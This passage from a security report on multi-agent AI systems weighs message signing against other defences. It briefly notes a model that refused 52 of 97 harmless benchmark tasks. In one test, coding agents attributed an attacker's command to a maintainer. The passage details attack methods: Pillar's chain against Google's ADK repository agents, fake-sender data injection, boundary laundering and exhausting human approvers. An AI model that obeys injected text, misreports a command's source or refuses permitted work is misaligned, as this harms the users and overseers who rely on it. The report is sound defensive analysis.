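To sign a card, the publisher's software leaves out the signature field, puts the rest in canonical form and signs it with a private key. A short header, which the signature also covers, names the signature algorithm and the key. It may also give a web address where clients can download the public key. To verify the card, the client leaves out the signature field, puts the rest in canonical form and checks the signature with the public key. A card can carry several signatures, so a publisher can add one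 with a new key before retiring the old key.

The web address in the header is a weak point. An attacker who replaces the card can sign the false one with their own key and put that key's address in the header, so the signature will be valid. To detect this, the client needs a list of trusted keys or another way to connect the key to the organisation. Ghumare similarly distinguishes between the card's integrity, which a signature protects, and whether the client should trust the signer.

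Bernstein's *A2A v1.0* documents an open-source orchestrator that gives each installation its own Ed25519 key and publishes the public keys on the same server as the agent card. An attacker who takes over the server can therefore replace both the card and the keys, though a client that saved the key on an earlier visit would notice the change.

### Costs and adoption

Signing and verifying messages takes little computing time. According to the 2011 paper that introduced the Ed25519 signature scheme, a $390 quad-core processor could create 109,000 signatures per second, or verify 71,000 per second in batches. A signature adds 64 bytes to a message. Language models often take seconds to write an answer, so users wouldn't notice the extra time. These figures don't include fetching keys over a network or the staff time to maintain a register, rotate keys and investigate rejected messages. For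 a company with a few agents, that staff time probably costs more than the computing.

Organisations can support A2A without signing their agent cards. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, but didn't say how many signed their cards. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* notes that A2A has supported card signing since version 0.3 but doesn't enforce it, which makes impersonation possible. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on card signing and verification separately, so clients may not check signatures even when a publisher signs every card.

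Support for the current version also arrived gradually. AI Era dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. Ghumare reports that the JavaScript kit reached its own version 1.0 on 22 July, and according to MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes*, the company moved from version 0.3 to 1.0 on 3 August. Card signatures already existed in 0.3, but version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them. Systems still using 0.3 may therefore have more trouble verifying each other's cards.

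## Why can a correctly authenticated message still be poisoned?

A valid signature shows that a payment order was signed with the orchestrator's key and hasn't been changed since. It doesn't show that the account in the order belongs to the merchant, or that no outsider influenced the orchestrator when it wrote the order. If a stranger's email led the orchestrator to choose the wrong account, the orchestrator's software would still sign the order as usual.

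*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent with valid credentials that an attacker has subverted through injection. But an attacker doesn't always need to hijack an agent. As *SPA* (2026) points out, an agent that follows the user's plan step by step can still send a transfer to an account the attacker chose.

### The confused deputy in the purchasing system

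Suppose the purchasing company signs every message and every row of its supplier table. A stranger then poses as the paper merchant and emails the company a new bank account number. The table below shows how the false number gets from the email to the payment.

| Signed item | What the signature shows | What a reader might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| The inbox agent's report of a new account | The inbox agent sent the report | The merchant wrote the email |
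| The orchestrator's order to update the supplier table | The orchestrator gave the order | Someone at the company approved the change |
| The new row in the table | The records agent wrote the row | The account belongs to the merchant |
| The order to pay €4,800 | The orchestrator ordered this payment | The account number came from a reliable source |

All four signatures are valid, and nobody has stolen a key. The attacker couldn't have edited the table or called the bank directly. The theft works because agents with permission to do these things acted on the attacker's email, which makes them confused deputies.

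Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. When a user without access to the billing file gave that file's name, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there.

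One traditional remedy is to make the user hand over permission along with the file name, so that the compiler acts on the user's authority instead of its own. In the purchasing system, a change to the supplier table would then need the authority of whoever asked for it, and the stranger who sent the email has none. But the records agent gets its order from the orchestrator, whose model wrote it after reading the company's instructions and the inbox agent's report in one context. Nothing in the order shows which of the two the account number came from.

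*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends treating prompt injection as an attack on an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the warning that developers may never be able to prevent it as completely as SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. The company's software can still refuse to change a bank account without an employee's approval, whatever the model writes. The Record's statement that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models is therefore too strong if it means that nothing from the older practice carries over.

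### How a bug report could start a privileged agent at Google

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can open an issue there to report a problem or a pull request to propose a code change, and Google used agents to help process both. Some agents handled submissions from the public and had few powers. Others could do more, but started only when a trusted person posted a particular kind of comment.

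*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), published by the security company Pillar Security on 3 August, describes how an outsider could get around this restriction. The triage agent, which sorted incoming pull requests, could only read, label and comment on them. But it commented through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so anything it posted counted as a comment from a trusted person.

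Lisichkin tested this in a replica of Google's set-up, with one of his own accounts as the bot. At first the triage agent ignored his injected request to post the comment, because its instructions told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He then presented the comment as a step that followed the guidelines, and the agent posted it. The comment started a privileged agent with no restrictions on the commands it could run, which gave him a way to extract its GitHub access token.

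The token could edit other people's comments, approve changes as GitHub's automation account and dismiss requests for review, but it couldn't change the code. An attacker could have used it to make a malicious pull request look as if both a person and an agent had approved it, although a maintainer would still have had to merge it.

Google soon added two more agents, one to analyse new issues and another to write fixes for them. These allowed a more serious attack:

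1. An outsider opens an issue that contains an injected instruction.
2. The analysis agent runs automatically, reads the issue and posts the comment that starts the fixing agent.
3. GitHub's automation checks that the comment comes from an owner, member or collaborator. It comes from adk-bot, so the check passes.
4. The fixing agent reads the same issue, which leads it to run the attacker's code on the machine that handles the job.
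5. The code sends the credentials on that machine to the attacker.

Google had limited the fixing agent's commands to Git and GitHub's command-line program, but the agent could also write files, and Git can run a program stored in a file. Pillar showed that an attacker could run code this way and steal adk-bot's access token. The machine also held a Google API key and a credential for Google Cloud. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) notes that the public record doesn't establish how much access the credentials gave. The flaw was in the repository's automation, not in the ADK package that developers install.

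According to The Hacker News, the central mistake was that the automation checked who had posted the command but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account. A signature on the comment would have been valid, because adk-bot did post it. Giving the public-facing agents a separate account without collaborator status would have helped more, because the automation would then have rejected their comments.

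### What Google fixed and what it disputed

Lisichkin reported the more serious attack on 5 June. Google deleted the automated jobs behind the two new agents, along with a third job, in a patch dated 9 June. According to the patch's description, the jobs processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. Lisichkin confirmed the removal on 2 July but noted that adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. On 4 August, The Hacker News found that all three jobs were still gone.

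Pillar recommends giving bots separate identities, narrowing the permissions of their tokens and tools, and starting privileged agents with a signal that untrusted text can't produce. For example, a maintainer could press a button that no agent's account can use.

Google accepted both reports but considered the danger smaller than Pillar did. It credited Lisichkin for the attack on the review process and hardened the repository, but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change and Google doesn't pay for attacks that need social engineering. In response to the attack through the fixing agent, Google said that code goes through an internal import and review step before it reaches its codebase, and that the cloud credential belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. It hadn't decided on a reward for this report when Pillar published its account.

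Google's extra review step is a reasonable way to address the risk of malicious code reaching ADK's users. It protects less against credential theft, because an attacker could misuse stolen credentials before anyone reviewed any code.

### Whether this was the first such case

Pillar calls this the first practical case of someone using one agent to exploit another in a production system, but independent coverage doesn't confirm that. The Hacker News reported the attack without repeating the claim, and the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, doesn't confirm it either.

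The claim also depends on what counts as a case. The vulnerable agents ran in Google's real repository, and one opened a pull request there on 4 June. Another researcher had already made the real triage agent post text he chose, and Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts. But Lisichkin tested the triage attack in a replica, and The Hacker News was still waiting for Pillar to say where it had tested the attack on the fixing agent.

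There is also no public evidence that criminals used either attack. The OECD entry classifies the case as an incident with actual harm, which goes further than the evidence supports. Pillar found a serious flaw in a production system and showed that it was exploitable, but did not show that anyone had used it in an attack.

### Content that imitates a verified sender

After software verifies a message's signature, the label naming the sender enters the model's context as text, alongside the message. The message can therefore contain a fake label. This is an example of what *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as untrusted input mimicking trusted input.

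*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) studies this problem. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the attacker controls the subject and body. Punctuation such as quotation marks and braces separates these fields. In agent data injection, the attacker puts similar punctuation in the body, followed by what looks like a second email from someone else. A conventional program treats all of this as the body of one email, but a model may interpret it as two emails.

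The paper expresses the attack as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

LLM(I, T, U ‖ A) ≈ LLM(I, T ‖ A, U)

where I is the instructions, T is the trusted data, U is the untrusted data and A is the attacker's text. The attacker can only add A to U, but the model responds almost as if A were part of T. In an ordinary instruction injection, the model would treat A as part of I.

A stranger could use this against the purchasing company by sending an email whose text includes a fake second email that appears to come from the merchant's verified address. The mail server would check only the real email, because the fake one is just text inside it.

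Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as who had written the first comment in a list. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% with descriptions of web pages. The imitation didn't have to be exact, since the attack still succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases when the attacker used dollar signs instead of quotation marks. It worked better when the fake fields formed a complete record.

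The researchers also attacked commercial products. They told three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to apply a fix from a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment that imitated a maintainer's made all three choose the stranger's command. When the agents asked the user to approve the command, they said it came from the maintainer.

Three web-browsing agents made a similar mistake with a fake button in a product review. An agent that was only supposed to summarise reviews could click "Buy Now". The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent that gave the elements of a page random identifiers the attacker couldn't predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

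In a larger test, agents running on GPT-5.2 did simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without added defences, 49.1% of the 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the 935 instruction injections. That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the instruction injections came from an existing benchmark and OpenAI had had time to train its models against similar ones, while the data injections were new.

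A filter for injected instructions detected none of the 108 attacks. Another defence checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, but the attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time because the agent was still trying to do what the user had asked. The table shows three defences that worked better.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
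| No added defence | 49.1 | 86.5 |
| Random codes in the field names | 28.7 | 83.3 |
| Rules that restrict tool calls | 22.2 | 81.4 |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0 | 36.5 |

The random codes act as a simple form of authentication inside the context. Software adds one to the name of every genuine field, and the attacker can't predict it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent adding up a list of payments included a fake payment even though its fields had the wrong code.

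Relying on the model to detect a wrong code is therefore risky. The inbox agent's software has a record of how many emails it fetched and who sent each one, so the software, rather than the model, can attach the sender's address to the report. The model then can't change the address, although it can still misreport what the email contained.

### Roles that agents claim for themselves

An agent can also mislead others about what it is allowed to do. In June 2026, Microsoft added seven categories to its list of failure modes, based on a year of its red team's attacks on deployed agent systems. One is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent gives a false identity or claims more permissions than it has, and the orchestrator doesn't verify the claim. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem, except that the attacker creates the confusion with natural language instead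 of system calls.

A hijacked inbox agent might tell the orchestrator that it speaks for the finance department and that a payment needs no further approval. Microsoft advises verifying agents' roles and rejecting roles that agents merely claim. If the orchestrator's software followed this advice, it would look up the inbox agent's key, find that this agent may only report on email, and reject the claim.

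The same check wouldn't stop the inbox agent from reporting a false change of bank details, since reporting such changes is its job. It also wouldn't have been enough in Google's repository, where GitHub had correctly recorded adk-bot as a collaborator. Verifying a role helps only if the role is no broader than the agent's work requires.

Microsoft's red team also attacked systems through legitimate agents. Its most reliable way in was injection through outside content, which it often combined with memory poisoning. It most consistently exploited human approval, either by wearing people down with repeated requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside input led to serious results, such as data theft, without anyone doing more than starting the agent.

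In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first learned how the system worked, often just by asking it. In the purchasing system, an attacker who learned that the records agent obeys the orchestrator would know to mislead the orchestrator.

Microsoft's summary describes these attacks as frequent but doesn't report how many there were or how often trust escalation occurred. Its advice on roles makes sense as engineering, but the summary doesn't show how much the advice reduced successful attacks.

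### The case for signing anyway

Supporters of authentication can accept that signed content may be false. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Google employees Saboo and Dong (2026) assume that an attacker can trick the model, and they combine signatures with other protections. In their example, a customer-service agent that refunds orders signs every change to the database with its own key, and the database verifies the signature before saving the change.

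If an intruder changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit reveals the change. But the signature is valid if a customer persuades the agent to approve $10,000, so Saboo and Dong add a separate program that compares requests with fixed business rules. Their demonstration includes only a sketch of this program, which checks refunds by looking for the figure 149.00 anywhere in the database command. A real system would compare the refund with the order.

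The strongest reason to sign messages is that it prevents forgery. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), a flaw in ADK let an attacker who could insert events into a session's history forge the confirmation needed to run a tool. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. If each confirmation had needed a signature tied to one particular tool call, the attacker would also have had to obtain the signing key or mislead whoever held it.

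Signatures also help an auditor trace false data. If 50 agents share one database login, any of them could have written a false account number. When each agent signs its rows with its own key, the auditor can start with the agent that signed the false row and examine what it read before writing it. This would have worked less well in Google's repository, where several agents used adk-bot's credentials. The signature identifies only the agent that was misled, so the auditor still has to find the misleading email and work out who wrote it.

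Finally, a record of where content came from isn't much use if an attacker can rewrite it. The inbox agent's software could sign a report that the new account number came from an outside email. If every later message had to include that signed report, the records agent's software could check the number's origin and hold the change for an employee to review. Nobody could alter the report to pass the number off as the company's own data.

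Neither Google's article nor Microsoft's measures how many attacks signing prevents. The benefit depends on how an attacker is likely to get in. A company whose agents send orders through someone else's broker has a lot to gain from signing. The purchasing company's most likely attacker sends an email, so signing would mainly help the company investigate the theft afterwards.

### What signing does to each attack

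The table assumes that every message and stored record carries a signature, that ordinary software checks it, and that nobody has stolen a key.

| Attack | What signing does | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an order inside a message broker | Reveals the change | Software that rejects unsigned orders |
| Forging an approval | Prevents it | A link between the approval and one specific action |
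| Sending an old order again | Nothing by itself | A record of the orders already accepted |
| Deleting or delaying an order | Nothing by itself | Sequence numbers and expiry times |
| Claiming a higher role | Prevents it if the key register lists each agent's role | Roles no broader than the work requires |
| Editing a row in a shared store | Reveals the edit | Version numbers kept elsewhere, in case someone restores an old row |
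| Sending false facts by email | Nothing, but shows which agent passed them on | Confirmation from an independent source |
| Hijacking an agent with an injected instruction | Nothing, because the agent's messages are validly signed | Limits on what the agent can do |
| Returning a false answer from a compromised service | Nothing, because the service can sign the false answer | A second source with separate data |
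| Imitating a verified sender inside a message | Nothing once the model reads both as text | Software that handles the sender's identity outside the model |
| Starting a privileged agent through a trusted account | Nothing, because the trusted account really sent the command | Separate accounts and a start signal that untrusted text can't produce |

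## Which other defences work, and how well have they been measured?

Signing doesn't protect the purchasing company from the attack it is most likely to face, an email with a false bank account number. Other defences are meant to stop the email from influencing a payment, or to limit the loss if it does. Researchers have tested several of them, but mostly against injected instructions rather than false facts, and mostly with attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

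### Labels that survive a summary

Software can easily label an email with its origin when it arrives. The inbox agent's summary of that email is harder to label, because it is new text written by the agent's model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) argues that many defences against injection fail at this point because they assume that the system can recognise untrusted text on entry, but a sub-agent's output looks like the system's own. In an example in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a shared tool returns the expected data with an instruction hidden in it. One agent then summarises the answer for another, and the summary includes the instruction.

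The usual solution is to give every output the labels of everything the model had in its context. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this rule in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. In its simplest form, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the symbol ⊔ gives the label for anything derived from two sources:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

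U ⊔ U = U

A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. If Anna or Ben could have written one document and Ben or Carla another, the label on a summary of both lists all three. To preserve secrecy, only people who may read both documents may read the summary. If Anna and Ben may read the first and Ben and Carla the second, only Ben may read the summary.

The software keeps these labels outside the text, so a model can't drop one by rewording an email, and an attacker can't forge one by writing it in the message. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for the security of agent communities, includes 28 attack strategies, among them forged source markers and "provenance laundering", in which an attacker moves content from file to file until its restriction is no longer obvious.

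Labels can spread to text that doesn't need them. Once the inbox agent has a stranger's email in its context, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, including sentences unrelated to the email. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those messages.

In the experiments by Ahad and colleagues, FIDES also lost most of its labels when the software saved a document and retrieved it in a later session. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) still lists tracing poisoned messages and memory entries across agents as an open question.

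### Rules for labelled data

A label only helps if a rule uses it. FIDES checks its rules in ordinary code before each tool call, so the wording of an email cannot create an exception. One rule allows a consequential action, such as sending money, only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it.

If the first rule applied to the whole context, an agent couldn't pay anyone after reading a single outside email. FIDES therefore puts untrusted data in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name but not its contents, and can pass the variable to a tool. A separate model with no tools can read the contents and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A yes or no can't carry an injected instruction, although it can still be wrong.

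FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message but accept untrusted text in the body. Similarly, when the purchasing company makes a payment, the invoice number could come from an email, but the account number should have to come from a source that outsiders can't influence. A rule that checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted could let through a false account number in a variable.

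Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without rules carried out 152 injections, while FIDES with its rules carried out none. Both figures come from a manual review, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring gave 160 and three. Costa and colleagues reasonably discounted some cases, such as actions that the rules had blocked. But they also discounted attacks that changed only the text of an answer, and in a group of agents, altered text can be enough to mislead the next agent.

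FIDES reportedly completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent working under the same rules but without FIDES's variables. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 84 |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 42 |
| FIDES, with rules | 50 |

FIDES lost about 34 percentage points compared with an unprotected agent. Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the rules are meant to stop an untrusted file from triggering a payment. A company whose agents mainly process outside documents would run into this often. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and raised FIDES's advantage over the basic agent to 16%.

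### Protecting the boundary between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect the group. The work started from CaMeL, a design for single agents. CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that specifies which tools the agent may call and when. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. An injected instruction can influence the second model's answer, but it can't add a step to the program because the program has already been written.

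In a demonstration, an orchestrator directed a database agent and a notification agent, and all three used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarising all job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator treated this text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the orchestrator then put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats anything from the orchestrator as its user's request. That agent's planning model read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the details. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

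They also prove that the weakness is general when agents form a tree, in which each agent takes orders from one parent. If there are at least two agents and one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data into an agent's plan. The agent that reads the data can put it in an instruction to an agent below it, or return it to its parent, which includes it in the next instruction. The proof assumes that agents can handle any request to call one tool and use the result in the next call. It shows that a dangerous request exists, but not how common such requests are.

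Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model can read the instruction but not the variables. Ordinary software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and keeps a record of where each variable came from attached to it. In the purchasing system, the orchestrator would write "Pay this invoice" as the instruction and send the amount and account number as variables.

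Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. For each model and set-up, they ran 949 cases with an injection and 97 harmless tasks. "Separate" in the table means each agent used CaMeL on its own.

| Model | Attack success (%): none / separate / multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed (%): none / separate / multi-CaMeL |
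|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is only 0.4% for each model. But most of the improvement came from protecting the agents separately. Judging from the percentages, only nine attacks got through that protection, all by boundary laundering.

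The defence greatly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. GPT-4.1 completed about two-thirds fewer than before. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 20.6 percentage points on this benchmark, where no attack had succeeded against it even without the defence. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks, GPT-5.5's rate fell by only 8 points and Claude Fable 5's by 20.5. Claude Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks.

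Most of the failures happened because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can make an extra call when a result shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its program already contains.

Multi-CaMeL as tested would not have stopped the false account number. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all rules about data, so the number could have reached the payment agent in a variable, and the agent would have paid that account. A rule like those in FIDES could block this, and multi-CaMeL keeps the record of origin that such a rule needs, but Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test the combination.

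Untrusted data can also affect which of the plan's steps run. If the plan is to update the supplier table whenever a merchant reports a new account, a false email can trigger the update. The software may also fail to label a value as untrusted when the value depends on which steps ran. The design covers only agents arranged in a tree, so it does not protect shared stores, message queues or agents that communicate as equals.

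### One test of four defences

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested signing, filtering, narrow permissions and anomaly detection on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They identified 14 attack routes in four groups and prepared 50 attack texts for each. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the first row, the only protection was an instruction in each agent's system prompt to reject unauthorised requests.

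| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing and provenance records | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Filtering | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Narrow permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

**Permissions.** Paul and Nandy gave each agent access only to the tools its role required, and a gateway outside the model refused all other calls. As expected, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It did nothing against attacks carried in messages between agents, which still succeeded 31% of the time.

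Permissions still help because they limit the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. The purchasing company's bank could refuse payments above €5,000 or to accounts that no employee has approved. But the payment agent needs permission to pay suppliers, and an attacker can exploit that permission by supplying a false account number. Limits on single actions can also fail when agents combine their permissions. OWASP describes a rogue agent that sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with few privileges, whose partial approvals together bypass a manual check. The bank would therefore need a daily limit as well as a limit per payment.

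One filter checked the format and length of everything entering or leaving an agent, and used a small classifier to look for instructions. It cut successful injections through tool outputs by 78% and took 12 milliseconds each time. The classifier's false-positive rate was 2.3% per message. A typical job involved 15 messages, so if false alarms were independent, about 29% of harmless jobs would trigger at least one. Like other filters that look for instructions, it would miss a false account number.

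**Anomaly detection.** A separate monitoring agent compared messages with a map of who normally sends what to whom. It flagged unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps in the wrong order. This worked well against attacks that redirected the orchestrator's work but poorly against those that followed the normal route. In the purchasing system, a change of bank details always goes from the inbox agent to the orchestrator to the records agent, whether it is genuine or fraudulent. The monitor also did not hold messages while it checked them, so a payment could be complete before anyone saw the alarm.

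When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, which makes them hard to act on. Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 84% of malicious messages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 messages, staff would get about 100 false alarms and, on average, less than one real one. Paul and Nandy don't give a false-alarm rate for their anomaly detector.

Paul and Nandy tested message signing together with provenance records, which list each message's origin and earlier contributors. Agents quarantined any unsigned message. Together, these measures cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but the study did not test signing alone.

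Signatures alone can't easily explain such a large drop. In the most successful attack of this kind, a compromised agent puts an instruction in its own output, which its software would sign as usual. The instruction would then have a valid signature, so Paul and Nandy's argument that an injected instruction can't forge one wouldn't apply. The provenance records may account for most of the drop, or the test attacks may have arrived unsigned.

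It is also odd that filtering had no effect on attacks between agents, since the filter checked every message and its length limit was meant to stop one of the four attack routes in that group.

### How far to trust the 4.2% figure

Paul and Nandy's main result is that all four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of routes in each group reproduces the 31.2% but gives 3.2% for the combined defences, and they don't explain the difference. The 2.8% also doesn't fit the number of attacks. Four routes with 50 attacks each make 200 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 200 gives 2.8%. The figure may combine several models or runs.

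They tested each route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate, which makes the undefended system look worse than it would with an average model. They revised failed attack texts until the texts got past the system-prompt instructions, but didn't adapt them to the four defences. They also don't report how many harmless tasks the protected system completed.

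The study is reasonable evidence that different defences stop different attacks. But it covers only one system, and its attackers didn't adapt to the defences, so it is weak evidence that another company could expect an attack success rate near 4%.

### Human approval

A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so it makes sense to have a person approve it first. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and leaving high-impact ones to people. Microsoft's red team wore reviewers down with requests, which is harder to do when reviewers see only the high-impact ones.

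Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe how groups of agents can make this worse. Five agents may turn one job into five approval requests, and an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. An approval screen may show "Update customer record" without showing the underlying database command. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers, so an attacker could submit one on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit. Generative AI drafted these scenarios and an expert reviewed them, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

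The purchasing company could require approval only when an account number is new or has changed. The approval request should show the old and new numbers and where the new one came from, and the software should reject the request if nobody answers in time. OWASP also suggests giving reviewers AI-written explanations so they can decide faster, but a misled agent can make a harmful action look safe, as in Choi and colleagues' test.

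### Requiring agents to agree

OWASP advises companies to require agreement among several agents before high-risk operations. Suppose five agents vote on whether an account number is genuine, and a false number fools each of them with probability 0.2. If they err independently, the chance that it fools at least three is:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%

Now suppose all five agents look the number up in the same poisoned record and react alike. Either all of them are fooled or none are, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as for a single agent.

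| How the agents err | Chance that each is wrong (%) | Chance that the majority is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | 5.8 |
| Partly together | 20 | 11 |
| Always together | 20 | 20 |
| Independently | 70 | 84 |

In the second row, a shared record has a 10% chance of fooling all five agents, and independent errors raise each agent's total error rate to 20%. The last row shows that voting increases the error rate when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. This could happen in practice, since several of the attacks on single agents succeeded more than half the time.

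Requiring all five agents to agree would cut the risk from independent errors to 0.03%, but it would leave the risk from a shared record at 20%. It would also let one compromised agent block every payment. Even without an attack, if each agent independently objected to 5% of genuine payments, the company would hold up about 23% of them.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, concludes that collective security depends on "independence, not only agreement". OWASP's advice is useful if the agents have different evidence, for example if one reads the archived contract while another asks the bank for the name on the account.

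### The 3f + 1 bound

A classical result in distributed computing gives the number of computers that a group needs to reach agreement when some of them are faulty. The faulty ones may do anything, including telling different lies to different members. To tolerate f of them, the group needs at least n computers, where:

n ≥ 3f + 1

The reason is easiest to see when messages can take arbitrarily long. The f faulty computers may never reply, so the group of n must be able to decide after n − f replies. Any two sets of n − f computers share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were faulty, they could support one decision in the first set and a different one in the second. At least one shared member must therefore be working correctly, which requires n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. Tolerating one faulty computer takes at least four computers, and tolerating two takes at least seven. Fewer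 are enough if messages always arrive within a known time and carry signatures that nobody can forge.

The bound guarantees that the honest members agree with one another, but not that they are right. If all five agents honestly report the false account number in the supplier table, the protocol works correctly and they agree on the thief's account.

It also assumes that no more than f members are faulty. This is plausible for computers that different organisations run with different software, but much less so for five copies of one model, because an email that hijacks one copy may hijack them all. The defence of shared records in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (2026) similarly assumes that an attacker can corrupt only a minority of agents and can't forge signatures.

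### What a good test measures

A defence can prevent every attack by blocking everything, so a test also has to measure how many harmless tasks the system completes, ideally both with and without attacks. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks in both cases, which suggests that an attacker couldn't easily stop it from working.

AgentDojo scores individual tasks, so it also misses the delayed effects of a poisoned memory. A better test would plant a false entry, restart the agents, give them new tasks and check whether the labels were still there.

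Small samples can make a defence look safer than it is. If no attack succeeds in 50 independent trials, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 5.8%, so the true rate could be that high. This bound also requires the trials to be independent. Paul and Nandy produced many of their attack texts from templates by changing names and formatting, so 50 of those provide less evidence than 50 separately written attacks.

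An attacker who keeps trying may well succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt has a 4.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 88%.

### Attackers who know the defence

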